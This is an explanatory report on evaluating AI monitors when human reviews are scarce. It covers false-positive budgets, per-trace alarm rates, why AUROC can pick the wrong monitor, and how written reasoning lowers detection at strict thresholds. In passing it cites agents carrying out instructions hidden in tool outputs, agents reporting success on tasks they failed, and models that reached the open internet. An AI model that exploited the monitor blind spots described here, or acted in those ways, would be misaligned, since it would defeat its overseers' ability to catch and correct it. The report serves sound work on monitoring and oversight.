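# Measuring how much extra compute improves an AI monitor when human reviews are limited

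## Monitors, extra compute and a limited number of human reviews

An AI monitor reads what another AI system does and gives the activity a suspicion score. The activity might be a single action, such as a command that a coding agent runs, or a trace, which is the record of one whole run. People review the cases with the highest scores and decide whether anything harmful happened. The monitor is often a language model instructed to look for certain kinds of harm, but it can also be a small classifier.

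Developers need monitors because AI agents produce far more activity than people can read. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic ran a two-stage sweep of 481 million transcripts to find models that had reached the open internet, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. A person reading a hundred transcripts a day would need 92,000 working days to read the flagged ones alone.

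Monitoring also takes substantial inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced monitoring for misaligned behaviour on all tool-using inference in the external deployment of GPT-6 Astra, which takes significant compute. A developer already using that much compute will want to know whether using more would catch more harmful activity, and the answer depends heavily on how the developer measures it.

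### Four counts and two rates

Suppose that an organisation's agents take 1,000,000 actions in a day. Twenty of them are attacks, meaning actions that do something harmful, and the rest are benign. The monitor scores every action and flags each one whose score reaches a threshold. Four counts describe the day:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Benign actions | 1,000 | 998,980 | 999,980 |
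| Total | 1,010 | 998,990 | 1,000,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks the monitor flags, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Many papers call this recall or detection rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases the monitor flags, here 1,000 of 999,980, or about 0.1%. An operating point is a threshold together with the FPR and TPR it produces.

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so it never reduces either rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold changes, and the area under it (AUROC) is a common one-number summary of a monitor's performance. The curve includes many thresholds that would flag more cases than any team could review. A team with a limited number of reviews is mainly interested in the thin strip at the left edge, where the FPR is low. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues,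 2025) measures performance in that strip by raising the threshold until the FPR is at most a chosen value, such as 1%, and reporting the resulting TPR.

Sometimes no threshold that flags anything fits the review budget. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) had language models score agent traces from 1 to 10, which limits the number of possible thresholds. If a monitor gives the top score to some share of benign traces, any threshold that flags anything has an FPR of at least that share. On traces where a tool's output carried a malicious instruction, one of their monitors could not get its FPR below 63%. A 0.1% budget is much harder to meet, because giving the top score to just two benign actions in a thousand exceeds it.

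### From a review budget to a false-positive rate

An audit budget is the number or share of cases that people can afford to review. Let *N* be the number of cases, *B* the number of reviews and π the share of cases that are attacks. The monitor then raises

flags = *N* × [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

Setting the flags equal to *B* and solving for the FPR gives

FPR = (*B*/*N* − π × TPR) / (1 − π).

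With 1,000 reviews a day for 1,000,000 actions, 20 attacks and a TPR of 50%, the highest FPR the team can handle is 0.099%. The table rounds this to 0.1%, which would require ten more reviews a day than the team has. When attacks are this rare, the highest FPR the team can handle is nearly equal to the share of actions it can review.

In a test set with many attacks, the share of all traces flagged can be very different from the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of benign traces flagged. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. If half the test set is attacks and the rule is "review 0.1% of everything", a decent monitor could fill its whole budget with attacks, and the result would not measure false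 alarms. Pramod and colleagues avoid this by defining the budget on benign traces alone, because the FPR does not change with the share of attacks.

Precision, the share of flags that are real attacks, does change with it:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

In the example, 10 of the 1,010 flags are real, so precision is about 1%. Reviewing these flags is still far better than reviewing at random, since a reviewer who picked 1,000 random actions each day would find one attack every fifty days. Abbasi and colleagues show that a detector with a respectable AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Their logistic regression on tool calls and behaviour had an AUROC of 0.879. At a 2% attack rate, with a threshold chosen on training data, it raised 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

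The FPR also depends on the kind of benign traffic. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign traces and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are easy to mistake for attacks. A threshold that fits the review budget on one stream of traffic may therefore exceed it on another.

Suppose the monitor's TPR improves from 50% to 60% at the same FPR. Reviewers then find 12 attacks a day instead of 10, and miss 8 instead of 10. They read about 84 flags for each attack they find, down from 101. The organisation could also find the two extra attacks by lowering the old monitor's threshold and reviewing more flags, so the improvement can be measured in reviews saved. If the old monitor reaches a TPR of 60% only at an FPR of 0.2%, the better monitor saves roughly 1,000 reviews a day.

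Whether extra compute is cheaper than extra reviews depends on the cost of a review. *Escalate or Close* (2026) calculates this for web traffic, where a fast model screens every request and a slower, more expensive tier examines the ones it escalates. If 5% of requests are escalated, the slow tier costs more in total than the fast model once one examination costs more than 20 fast calls. That threshold rises to 100 calls at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. In the running example, if we assume a human review costs $5, the day's 1,000 reviews cost as much as a monitor that costs half a cent per action. If the monitor is far cheaper than that, spending on compute can increase before it matches the cost of the reviews.

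### A rate per step is not a rate per trace

Everything so far counted single actions. Agents work in long runs, though, and a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm in each one. If each benign step has probability *p* of a flag, independently of the others, a benign trace of *n* steps has probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

of at least one flag. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 50 this is about 4.9%. The million actions of the example would make 20,000 such traces, and some 980 of them would contain a flag. A team whose reviewers read only the flagged action faces 1,000 short reviews. A team whose reviewers must read the whole trace to make sense of the flag faces almost as many reviews, each perhaps fifty times as long. To keep the FPR at 0.1% per trace, the rate per step would have to fall to about 0.002%.

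Treating false alarms as independent is a simplification, because they tend to bunch in the same few traces. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured this effect in a setting where one agent repeatedly presses another to reveal a secret. The detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the pressed agent's internal activations. Its threshold flagged 5% of benign calls to the model. Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls, so if flags were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one, compared with the 59% that actually did.

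That is still most of the harmless episodes. A second threshold, strict enough to flag only about one refusing episode in twenty, cut the share of leaking calls caught from 82% to 21%. The same probe on the same episodes therefore has two very different detection rates "at 5%", and a reader can't tell which to expect without knowing whether the 5% is per call or per episode. Raghav chooses between them by what a flag triggers. If a flag sends one call to a reviewer, the rate per call determines the workload; if it halts the agent, the rate per episode matters.

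False positives also compound across detectors. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, found that seven detectors, each with its own 10% false-positive budget, together sent 47% of cases to review. Its remedy is to fit a single budget on the detectors' combined score.

Counting by trace also gives the monitor many chances to catch an attack, because a flag on any step usually counts, even one that has little to do with the harm. Pramod and colleagues checked for this on traces in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. At a 10% FPR, most of their monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of those traces. The first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal in only 14% to 50% of them, mostly because the monitors flagged too early. An early flag may do no harm in an audit after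 the fact, but if the monitor stops the agent, it interrupts work that has not yet gone wrong.

### A fixed rate or a fixed number of reviews

A team can allocate its human reviews in two ways. It can fix the threshold, which also fixes the FPR on a known kind of traffic, and accept however many flags result. Or it can rank the day's cases by score and review the top *k*, which fixes the workload but lets the threshold vary. In the running example, the two methods differ by ten flags in a thousand.

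A fixed FPR and top *k* give different results when traffic changes. If the agents take 1,200,000 actions one day, a fixed FPR of 0.1% produces about 1,200 false alarms and leaves some 200 flags unreviewed. Under top *k*, the reviewers still read 1,000 cases, but the cut-off rises, so attacks that would have made the list the day before may no longer make it. Top *k* also needs scores for the whole batch before it can select cases, so it suits an audit the next morning but can't be used to block an action before it runs.

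The share of cases flagged and the FPR also differ when the thing to catch is common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares ways to detect agents that report success on tasks they failed. With each method allowed to flag 10% of cases, a small trained detector found 72% of the false successes and the best language-model judge found 13%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms, which implies that about 7% of all cases were false successes and that the FPR was about 5% for the detector and nearly 10% for the judge. The FPRs differ at the same workload because the detector's extra true catches take up places on the list that false alarms would otherwise fill. Comparing methods at equal workload is fair for a review team, but the results do not carry over to a setting where failures are a hundred times rarer. A TPR at a fixed FPR does, provided that the cases themselves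 stay similar.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every attack they are shown. If they recognise only a share *r*, the expected number of attacks caught is the total number × TPR × *r*. With *r* at 80%, raising TPR from 50% to 60% increases the catch from 8 to 9.6 attacks a day. The gain falls from 2 attacks a day to 1.6, but it is still a fifth of the original catch. This calculation also assumes that *r* is the same for every attack. The attacks that a monitor finds only with extra compute are plausibly the subtle ones, and reviewers may miss those more often. If they recognise only one of the two extra attacks, the gain drops to one attack a day. An explanation from the monitor could raise *r* by showing reviewers where to look.

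Published figures rarely let readers separate these effects. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a set of recommendations from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of the flagged attacks get through later filters and reach a person. GovAI asks companies to report separately the share of test attacks that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate.

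### Ways to spend more compute on a monitor

The most direct way to use extra compute is to have the monitor reason for longer. The monitor writes out an analysis before it gives its score, and Pramod and colleagues estimate that step-by-step reasoning makes it write ten to a hundred times as much text per decision.

Another way to use extra compute is to have the same monitor score each case several times and average the scores. Pramod and colleagues averaged five runs for the models they served themselves. Averaging reduces random variation and makes the scale finer. A single whole-number score from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, while the average of five has 46. A finer scale gives more thresholds to choose from, but it doesn't help with a benign case that gets a 10 every time.

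A developer can also switch to a larger model. One of Pramod and colleagues' monitors improved from an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.98 on malicious tool outputs as model size increased from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters within one family. On harmful goals split into small requests, even the 2-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of at least 0.90, so there was less room for larger models to improve. Showing the monitor more of the trace also takes more compute. If a monitor rereads the whole history at every step, the total text it processes grows roughly with the square of the trace's length.

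The last option is to use several stages, where a monitor that needs little compute reads everything and passes the suspicious cases to one that needs more. The first stage can raise many false alarms because no person sees them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Anthropic to stop people from extracting dangerous weapons information from a model. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The final version used a probe as its first stage, flagged 0.05% of production traffic and needed about a fortieth as much compute as their single-stage baseline.

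However, the second stage cannot correct the first stage's misses. In *Escalate or Close*, a capable model working alone caught 99% of one family of web attacks absent from training. When a simple text classifier screened the traffic first and forwarded the top 20% to the model, the two together caught 19%. Extra compute in the second stage could not have recovered the rest, because those requests never reached it.

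These options use different amounts of compute and can be combined. A monitor that improves on average may not improve at an FPR of 0.1%. A developer needs to know how many more attacks the extra compute catches at the same number of reviews, and how much more capable the model would have to be to catch as many without it. If longer reasoning raises the share of attacks the example monitor catches from 50% to 60%, the monitor catches two more attacks a day.

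## Why the area under the ROC curve can pick the wrong monitor

Suppose a developer gives a monitor more compute and its AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.89. The review team could still go from finding four attacks a day to finding one every four days. AUROC averages a monitor's detection rate over the whole ROC curve, but a team with 1,000 reviews for a million actions can use only the curve's left edge.

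### What AUROC measures

For any FPR *u* between 0 and 1, let TPR(*u*) be the highest TPR that a threshold can reach with an FPR of at most *u*. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) defines the area as

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(*u*) d*u*.

The area under the ROC curve is the average TPR across all FPRs, weighted equally. An FPR of 60%, at which reviewers would have to read about 600,000 benign actions a day, counts as much as an FPR of 0.1%.

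AUROC is also a probability. Draw one attack and one benign case at random, and call their scores *S*⁺ and *S*⁻. Then

AUROC = Pr(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ Pr(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻).

The two definitions agree (leaving ties aside) because the benign case's score can serve as the threshold. Since the case is random, the FPR at that threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the TPR is the chance that a random attack scores higher. Averaging this TPR over all benign cases therefore gives the average TPR over all FPRs, which is the integral. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a monitor that ranks every attack above every benign case has an AUROC of 1. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that the probability definition includes no threshold, although anyone who deploys a monitor has to set one.

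The TPR can't exceed 1, so FPRs from 0 to α contribute at most α to the AUROC. If two monitors' ROC curves differ only at FPRs below 0.1%, their AUROCs differ by at most 0.001, which usually disappears when a paper rounds to two decimals.

In an extreme version of the running example, 1,000 of the 999,980 benign actions score higher than all twenty attacks, and the rest score lower. Every attack outscores 99.9% of benign actions, so the AUROC is 0.999. The team reviews the 1,000 highest-scoring actions and finds no attacks.

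A monitor's AUROC limits its TPR at low FPRs. Suppose a monitor catches a share *p* of the attacks at a very low FPR and ranks the remaining attacks no worse than at random. Its AUROC is then at least about *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, so *p* can be at most about 2 × AUROC − 1. At a 0.1% FPR, the TPR could be anywhere from almost zero to about 50% for a monitor with an AUROC of 0.75, and from almost zero to about 78% for one with an AUROC of 0.89. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from AUROC alone which monitor catches more attacks at that FPR.

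### Two monitors whose ranking reverses

An example with normal score distributions shows how the ranking can reverse. Benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under both monitors. Attack scores have a mean of 1.5 under both, but a standard deviation of 2 under monitor A and 0.7 under monitor B.

Write μ for the mean of the attack scores, σ for their standard deviation, and Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The difference between a random attack score and a random benign score is itself normal, with mean μ and variance 1 + σ². The chance that this difference is positive is

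AUROC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)).

For A this is Φ(1.5/√5) = 0.75, and for B it is Φ(1.5/√1.49) = 0.89. At a threshold *t*, the FPR is 1 − Φ(*t*) and

TPR = Φ((μ − *t*) / σ).

An FPR of 1% requires *t* = 2.33, and an FPR of 0.1% requires *t* = 3.09. Putting these values of *t* into the formula gives the lower rows of the table.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| TPR at 50% FPR | 77% | 98% |
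| TPR at 10% FPR | 54% | 62% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 34% | 12% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 21% | 1% |

With twenty attacks a day and an FPR of about 0.1%, a team finds roughly four attacks a day using A and roughly one every four days using B.

B gives nearly every attack a moderately suspicious score. That is enough to separate a typical attack from a typical benign action, and most random pairs consist of typical cases. But among a million benign actions, about 1,000 score above 3.09 by chance, and B scores hardly any attacks that high. A gives some attacks scores that look harmless, but it gives others a 4 or a 5, which almost no benign action gets, and reviewers see only the actions with these very high scores.

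The two ROC curves cross at *t* = 1.5, where both monitors have a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 6.7%. A has the higher TPR at lower FPRs and B at higher ones. B has the higher AUROC because 93% of the FPR range lies above the crossing.

B is the wrong choice only where people read the flags directly and can read very few of them. As the first stage of a two-stage system that passes 10% of traffic to a stronger model, B would send that model more attacks than A would.

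Two monitors can also have the same AUROC and very different low-FPR performance. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated such a pair, and Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, repeated the simulation. All scores lie between 0 and 1. In the first classifier, the positives are spread evenly over that range and the negatives bunch near 0, with a Beta(1, 4) distribution. In the second, the negatives are spread evenly and the positives bunch near 1, with a Beta(4, 1) distribution. Both AUROCs are exactly 0.8, but at a 1% FPR the first classifier has a TPR of 32% and the second has a TPR of 4%. Few of the first classifier's negatives score high, so it can reach a 1% FPR with a lower threshold, which more positives exceed. Richardson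 and colleagues conclude that one should not compare AUROCs directly when the ROC curves cross.

A developer who adds compute risks turning a monitor like A into a monitor like B. Chegini and colleagues test for this kind of reversal by comparing reasoning with no reasoning at strict thresholds.

### Evidence from privacy research and from monitors

The argument became standard in research on membership inference, which asks whether a given record was in a model's training data. Researchers call these methods attacks, but this report calls them membership tests because it uses "attacks" for the harmful actions a monitor looks for. A membership test's TPR is the share of training records it correctly identifies, and its FPR is the share of other records it wrongly identifies as training records.

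In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs and held back another 25,000. The simplest membership test they tried labels a photograph as training data if the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, is low. On an even mix of the two sets, the test was right 60% of the time. But its TPR was 0% at a 0.1% FPR, and it was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

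The reason is that some photographs are easy to classify whether or not the classifier has trained on them. The test was right for only 48% of the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership, but for all of the 1% with the highest loss. It was good at recognising photographs that had not been in the training data, which raised its average accuracy but did not improve its performance at low false-positive rates. A monitor with the same flaw would be very good at recognising plainly harmless actions but useless for choosing which actions to review.

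Carlini and colleagues also compare two hypothetical tests. The first identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

Re-evaluating earlier tests in this way changed their ranking. The loss test had a higher average accuracy than another test (59.4% compared with 53.5%), but at a 0.1% FPR its TPR was 0%, while the other test's was 2.2%. Versions of the paper's own test had similar AUROCs, between 0.68 and 0.72, but their TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude. Access to the classifier's gradients raised AUROC but did not improve the TPR at low FPRs.

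Some of the paper's results show the effect of extra compute, in the form of more queries to the classifier. In an earlier test, querying the classifier 100 times per photograph did not improve results at low FPRs. In the paper's own test, going from 1 query to 18 raised the TPR by half at a 0.1% FPR, from 5.6% to 8.4%, and more than doubled it at a 0.001% FPR, from 1.0% to 2.2%. Going from 18 queries to 162 did not raise it further at either FPR.

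Research on later membership tests includes clear cases where the test with the lower AUROC is better at a low FPR. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) compared a new test with an existing one on AlexNet, an image classifier. The new test had the lower AUROC, 0.653 against 0.675, but at a 1% FPR it identified 30.5% of the training images, while the existing test identified 1.6%. The limit derived above helps explain this result. At a 1% FPR, a test with an AUROC of 0.653 can have a TPR of about 31% at most, so the new test was close to the limit. It recognised about three in ten training images and did little better than guess on the rest. A developer who chose by AUROC would have rejected the test that identified about 19 times as many training images at the FPR of interest.

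In *ImpMIA*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) found two tests with the same AUROC, 0.81, but TPRs of 0.11% and 2.76% at a 0.01% FPR. They also tried several ways of computing the final score in their own test, and the version with the highest AUROC, 0.85, had the lowest TPR at both of the strict FPRs they reported. The differences between versions were small, and some were within the variation between runs, but a developer who tunes a monitor's settings by AUROC could easily pick settings that lower its TPR at strict FPRs.

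These are all privacy tests, so they support the mathematical point but can't show how often it matters for monitors. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) comes closer, with a hardware monitor that checks an image classifier for signs of trouble. One candidate signal was the entropy of the classifier's output, which is high when the classifier is unsure. It had an AUROC of 0.836 for telling ordinary photographs from pictures of a kind the classifier had never trained on, but at a 1% FPR it caught only 2.8% of the unfamiliar pictures. Some ordinary photographs were hard to classify, so they had high entropy too and took up the top of the ranking.

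Gao tested monitors that read the internal activations of language-model agents. One monitor predicted whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold intended to keep the FPR at 5%, it caught none of 38 cases. The gap arises partly because Gao calculated the AUROC over single runs and the detection rate over cases of up to ten runs each, and partly because there were only 38 cases.

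Another of Gao's comparisons shows that AUROC can also understate an improvement. A monitor that used only the text to recognise high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.940. Adding the model's activations raised the AUROC only to 0.957, but it raised the TPR from 38% to 64% at thresholds intended to keep the FPR below 5%.

### Other ways to summarise a monitor

Partial AUROC is the area under only part of the ROC curve, usually from an FPR of 0 to some limit α. Dividing it by α gives the average TPR over that range. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) mentions biometric screening, where false positives are intolerable, and a 2008 breast cancer detection contest that scored entries over a clinically relevant range of FPRs. The raw areas are tiny. In the comparison by Kravchik Taub and colleagues, the areas up to a 1% FPR were 0.0017 and 0.000085,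 which correspond to average TPRs of 17% and 0.85%. Richardson and colleagues therefore use the McClish correction, which rescales the partial area so that random guessing scores 0.5, as it does with the full AUROC.

Partial AUROC is useful only if α is chosen well. Up to a 1% FPR, monitor A's average TPR is 28% and monitor B's is 6%. Up to 10%, the averages are 45% and 39%, but up to 20% they are 52% and 56%, so B ranks higher again. Richardson and colleagues describe a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, and suggest a partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10%. At that FPR there would be about 10,000 false positives, 100 times as many antibodies as the researcher could test.

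Gao trained a monitor to maximise partial AUROC up to a 10% FPR. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the TPR at the threshold for a 10% FPR rose from 78% to 81%, and the measured FPR fell. However, Gao had already looked at the test results before trying this, and a similar attempt aimed at a 5% FPR lowered the TPR from 72% to 57%.

Precision is what reviewers experience most directly. Rearranging its formula into odds separates the monitor's contribution from that of the base rate:

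precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR].

Precision depends on the monitor's ratio of TPR to FPR and on the share of attacks, π, which comes from the traffic or from whoever built the test set. A monitor with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0.1% has a precision of 99.8% on a test set that is half attacks, and only 1% in the running example. At a fixed FPR on the same data, precision ranks monitors in the same order as TPR, so either can be used to choose between them. But comparing precision across test sets can mislead, and so can expecting a benchmark's precision to hold in deployment.

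F1 combines precision and TPR as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR).

F1 includes precision, so it also depends on the share of attacks. The same monitor has an F1 of 0.67 on the balanced test set and 0.02 in the running example. A developer who tunes the threshold for the best F1 on balanced data also gets the wrong operating point. Monitor B reaches its best F1, 0.83, at a threshold that flags more than a quarter of benign actions, or over 250,000 false alarms a day. Monitor A's best F1 is 0.69, so choosing by F1 on balanced data leads to the same wrong monitor as choosing by AUROC.

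Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor classifies correctly, is least useful when attacks are rare. In the running example, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.998% accurate, while the monitor that catches half the attacks scores lower, at 99.9%. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the share of attacks, because it averages the TPR with the share of benign cases left unflagged. However, it gives a percentage point of FPR the same weight as a percentage point of TPR, although in the example a point of FPR is 10,000 false alarms and a point of TPR is a fifth of an attack. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that looks for early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy may overstate clinical usefulness for this reason.

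| Measure | What the developer must choose | Does it change with the share of attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Nothing | No |
| Partial AUROC | A range of FPRs | No |
| TPR at a fixed FPR | An FPR | No |
| Balanced accuracy | A threshold | No |
| Precision | A threshold | Yes |
| F1 | A threshold | Yes |
| Accuracy | A threshold | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Nothing | Yes |

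The last row refers to the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against TPR as the threshold moves. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer it to the ROC curve when positives are rare, because people tend to misread a low FPR as a sign that most flags are real. Richardson and colleagues reply that the precision-recall curve describes a classifier on one dataset. In their simulations, the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically as positives fell from half the data to 1%, while AUROC stayed the same. They tried to remove the effect of the base rate by subtraction, division and rescaling, but none of these worked.

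### The case for AUROC

Richardson and colleagues make the best case for AUROC, and much of it is right. Rare attacks do not inflate AUROC, but they do not inflate TPR at a fixed FPR either. This is a reason to avoid precision and F1, but it doesn't settle which part of the ROC curve to use. Richardson and colleagues themselves recommend measuring only the low-FPR part when the highest-scoring cases are of interest.

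Changes in the benign traffic affect both measures. Suppose a developer adds easy benign actions to a test set until they make up nine tenths of the benign cases, and every attack scores higher than all of these easy actions. Monitor A's AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.975 without any change to the monitor. Its TPR at a 0.1% FPR also rises, from 21% to 34%, because 0.1% of all benign actions is now 1% of the difficult ones. With either measure, comparing monitors across test sets requires knowing what benign cases each set contains.

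A better argument for AUROC is that it requires no choice of threshold. Benchmark designers don't know how many reviews their users will be able to do, and a single chosen FPR may suit none of them. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual conditions in systems trained by reinforcement learning, uses AUROC as its main measure for comparing detectors and reports errors at the operating threshold separately. It also uses AUROC's fixed baseline of 0.5 to check for misleading results. It applies the labels from disturbed runs to runs with no disturbance, where one detector still had an AUROC of 0.675. The excess over 0.5 must come from something other than the disturbance, such as scores that drift during a run.

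For human review, though, someone has to set a threshold when the monitor goes into use. A developer who chooses a monitor by AUROC in effect gives equal weight to every FPR up to 100%, which few review teams would knowingly accept.

AUROC is also less noisy than the TPR at a 0.1% FPR. With 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign traces, AUROC is computed from a million pairs, while the TPR depends heavily on the scores of the one or two most suspicious benign traces. This is an advantage when data are scarce, since comparing monitors reliably at a low FPR takes far more benign traces. But more data doesn't bring AUROC any closer to the TPR at a 0.1% FPR. In the example above, a developer with unlimited data would be more certain that B has the higher AUROC, and reviewers would still find fewer attacks with B.

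### Log-scale curves and FPRs chosen in advance

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole ROC curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten takes up the same distance. On an ordinary plot 10 centimetres wide, all FPRs below 0.1% fit into a tenth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic axis of the same width, running from 0.001% to 100%, they take up 4 centimetres. The curves of monitors A and B would cross well to the right of that stretch, so a reader could easily see that A is ahead throughout it.

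A logarithmic axis can't show an FPR of zero, so its left end depends on the size of the test set. With 10,000 benign traces, the lowest FPR above zero is 0.01%, or one false alarm. Richardson and colleagues point out that areas under such curves therefore can't be compared between datasets of different sizes. The left end is also the least reliable part of the plot. Kravchik Taub and colleagues had 10,000 records from outside the training data and treated results below a 0.1% FPR, or ten false positives, as unstable.

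For a short summary, Carlini and colleagues suggest the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Other fields have adopted this practice. *WaveDetect* (2026), which presents a detector of machine-written text, reports the TPR at a 0.1% FPR because AUROC may obscure weaknesses there. Results at a single FPR don't show whether the monitors' ranking changes nearby, so it makes sense to report the TPR at the FPR that matches the review budget and at FPRs ten times lower and higher. For a team with a budget of 0.1%, those FPRs are 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, where monitor A has TPRs of 13%, 21% and 34% and monitor B has TPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 12%.

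The developer should fix these FPRs before seeing any results, because when two curves cross, someone who picks the FPR afterwards can make either monitor look better. At a 10% FPR, B beats A by 62% to 54%. A paper that reported only that comparison would be accurate but would lead a team with 1,000 reviews to choose the wrong monitor. The comparison at 10% is appropriate for a first-stage monitor that forwards a tenth of its traffic, because that is the FPR at which it will run.

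## What longer reasoning does to a monitor's scores at strict thresholds

In October 2025, Chegini and colleagues at Apple tested how reasoning before the verdict affects a classifier at strict thresholds. Reasoning usually made their classifiers more accurate, but at a 1% FPR it made them catch fewer bad cases, which is the kind of reversal that monitors A and B illustrate.

### The same models with reasoning on and off

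The team used two tasks. In the first, a classifier decides whether a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's response, is unsafe. In the second, it reads a question, a source passage and an answer, and decides whether the answer is a hallucination, meaning the passage does not support it.

Eleven open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, did one or both tasks. Three had been fine-tuned for their task, and three others reason by default. Each model did its task once with written reasoning before the verdict and once without. To switch off reasoning in the models that reason by default, the team started their output with an empty reasoning section.

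A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Chegini and colleagues started the answer for the model, so that the next token would be the verdict, and computed

score = P("Unsafe") / [P("Unsafe") + P("Safe")].

With reasoning on, they did the same after the model finished reasoning. The hallucination score used that task's two verdicts in the same way. The table gives averages over the test sets for two of the fine-tuned classifiers, each with 8 billion parameters.

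| | Accuracy | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 3% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text, reasoning off | 76.9% | 0.884 | 40.0% | 54.8% | 62.6% |
| Unsafe text, reasoning on | 80.6% | 0.855 | 13.8% | 32.2% | 46.0% |
| Hallucinations, reasoning off | 71.9% | 0.843 | 46.5% | 53.8% | 59.0% |
| Hallucinations, reasoning on | 83.0% | 0.876 | 35.4% | 53.0% | 60.5% |

Reasoning made the safety classifier more accurate but cut its TPR at a 1% FPR by about two thirds. At a 0.1% FPR, the TPR fell from 19.8% to 3.7%. With twenty attacks a day, a monitor with those rates would catch about four without reasoning and fewer than one with it. AUROC fell too, so a developer checking it would have had some warning. For the hallucination classifier, AUROC would have hidden the problem, because it rose with reasoning even though TPR fell at strict thresholds. The ROC curves with and without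 reasoning crossed somewhere between a 3% and a 5% FPR.

The team made nineteen comparisons, each of one model on one task, and the average TPR at a 1% FPR was higher without reasoning in all of them. The gap varied widely. On unsafe text, QwQ-32B, a model that reasons by default, had a TPR of 31.7% without reasoning and 8.1% with it, while Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning had 31.8% and 29.5%. The safety classifier in the table is Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on examples with written reasoning. Fine-tuning raised its TPR without reasoning to 40.0% and lowered its TPR with reasoning to 13.8%, so most of the classifier's gap came from fine-tuning. Reasoning improved accuracy less consistently than it lowered the TPR at strict thresholds. For example, it made Llama-3-8B slightly less accurate on unsafe text before fine-tuning.

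### How confident mistakes use up the false-alarm budget

Without reasoning, the fine-tuned safety classifier gave many texts scores between 0.3 and 0.7. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, a shift researchers call polarisation.

Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that the TPR at a given FPR depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Polarisation therefore does harm only when it changes that ranking. For example, a benign case that used to score 0.5, below most attacks, may now score 0.99, in the middle of them. If instead every score above 0.5 moved closer to 1 and kept its place in the order, a developer could raise the threshold and catch exactly the same attacks.

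To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the score at that point. One safe request's estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The average score across several models' false positives also climbed steadily. Some rise was almost inevitable because the team picked cases that ended as false positives. The size of the rise is more informative, because the scores reached near certainty when anything just above 0.5 would have made these cases false positives.

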